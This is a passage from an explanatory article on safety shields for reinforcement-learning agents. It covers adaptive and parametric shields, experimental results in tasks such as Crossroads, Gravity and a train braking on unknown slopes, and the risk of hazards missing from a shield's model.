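These tests are too small to confirm the guarantee by themselves, so its support comes from the proof. Each evaluation used 15 runs, repeated for three random seeds, and a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of runs would complete 15 runs without a violation 46% of the time. The method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

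*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a related shield from a fixed dataset, without a simulator. This shield also has a guarantee that holds with high probability, and it too may block more actions than a shield with the true probabilities would.

### Learning the model while the shield is on

If there is neither a simulator nor a dataset, the agent must collect data while it acts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a list of each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. As the agent learns, the method counts outcomes, uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 runs. In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent could still survive the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability, assuming the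 worst probabilities in the ranges. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

A cautious shield that learns from the agent's data can keep blocking safe actions indefinitely. It blocks actions that look risky from the data, but also actions with too little data to judge, so the agent never collects the data needed to unblock the safe ones. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does on 5% of steps. In two of the five tasks, agents that explored only within the shield failed to find the more rewarding routes. But ignoring the shield leaves the agent unprotected on about five steps in a run of 100.

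Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues tested 21 configurations with 100 training runs each. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield calculated from the true probabilities. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, although their reward included a strong penalty for violations. In the Crossroads task, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs without a shield and in 0% with the adaptive shield. In Gravity, where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the figures were 99.2% and about 4%. For the unshielded agents, the checkpoint rewards outweighed the penalty.

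In Gravity, the shielded agents were safer but earned far fewer points. Excluding penalties, the unshielded agent earned 30.4 points, the agent with the true-model shield 19.9 and the agent with the adaptive shield 8.3. The drop to 19.9 comes from avoiding crashes, and the further drop to 8.3 comes from not knowing the probabilities.

The exception to the good safety results was a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random. The adaptive shield's final policy was unsafe in about 8% of runs, and it earned slightly more reward than the true-model shield by taking slightly more risk. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so the ranges there were narrow. Less familiar routes had wide ranges, which made them look more dangerous even where they were safer, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar route. Planning for the worst case can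 make an agent less safe if it has explored unevenly.

More frequent updates did not help in this task. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of runs with an update every 250 runs, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. Each new shield also changes which actions are available, so the agent effectively has to adapt to a new task. In several tasks, the agent's reward dropped after an update and then recovered.

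A shield with correct probabilities can still fail if it looks too few steps ahead. In Crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and must follow it for 100 steps, and the more rewarding road becomes dangerous later.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe runs, Crossroads | Unsafe runs, Gravity | Reward, Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
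| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

With a horizon of 75 steps, the shield in Crossroads was no better than having no shield, because the agent could no longer turn back by the time the danger came into view.

### Shields that loosen as the agent measures its surroundings

The method in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relies more on a human expert, who writes down the laws of motion with some quantities unknown and proves that a rule for choosing actions is safe whenever those quantities lie within given bounds. The agent's measurements then tighten the bounds, so the rule allows more actions.

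One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. At speed v, with brakes that slow it by B and a slope that speeds it up by at most F, it needs a distance of

v² / (2 × (B − F))

If the train travels at 30 metres per second, B is 1 m/s² and F could be as high as 0.3, the shield has to reserve 643 metres. Measurements of the slope's effect average 0, but each has a typical error of 0.1. If the shield accepts only a 1 in 100 million chance of error, a single measurement is too noisy to improve the bound. Averaging 100 measurements lowers the bound to 0.056 and the required distance to 477 metres.

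Each such calculation uses up part of a safety budget, which is the maximum total probability allowed for the shield to rely on a wrong bound. In tasks where every run had new surroundings, the budget was one in 10 million per run, so the chance of any violation in 10,000 runs was at most 0.1%. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the shield remains valid. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it has to decide before seeing their values, because otherwise it could keep only the measurements that happened to permit faster driving.

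Feng and colleagues compared their shields with fixed shields, which never tighten their bounds, and with unshielded agents given the same measurements. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the last column shows the number of crashes in 10,000 steps after training.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, loosening shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes after training, no shield |
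|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 | 1.3 |
| Train on new tracks, irregular slopes, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 | 0 |
| Train on new tracks, smooth slopes, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 | 25 |

Agents with either kind of shield never crashed. The loosening shields recovered about half of the return lost with the fixed shield on the hilly track and almost all of it in the aircraft task. In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge at night. With a fixed shield it can never cross, because the shield never lets it use what it sees. With a loosening shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

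The simulators in these experiments matched the shields' models, so the zero crash counts are weak evidence of how safe a real train would be. If the train's sensor consistently erred in one direction, averaging 100 measurements would raise the shield's calculated confidence in a false bound.

### Hazards outside the rule or the model

No amount of data can prove that an event is impossible. Robust shielding therefore needs a list of possible outcomes, or an assumed minimum probability for any event that can happen. Suppose the designer of a shield for the large driving map assumes a minimum of 1%. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 crash-free entries into a cell are then enough to rule out a crash there. But if entering the cell causes a crash once in 1,000 times, the assumption is false. There is still about a 9% chance that 2,400 entries will produce no crash, in which case the shield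 will treat the cell as completely safe.

Adaptive probabilistic shielding also relies on a given list of outcomes, and the safety theorem of Feng and colleagues applies only if the real environment fits the expert's model. Extra outcomes in the model only make a no-crash shield stricter, but a missing one can make it unsafe. If ice forms on the detour and the model lists no crash there, the shields described here let the car onto the ice. They will keep doing so, however many crashes are recorded, until someone adds that outcome to the model. The same applies to a hazard that the rule leaves out.

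The crash penalty still applies to these hazards, and the agent can learn from any crashes they cause in training. If the shield later fails to detect a hazard it used to block, the agent has no experience of crashes from that hazard.
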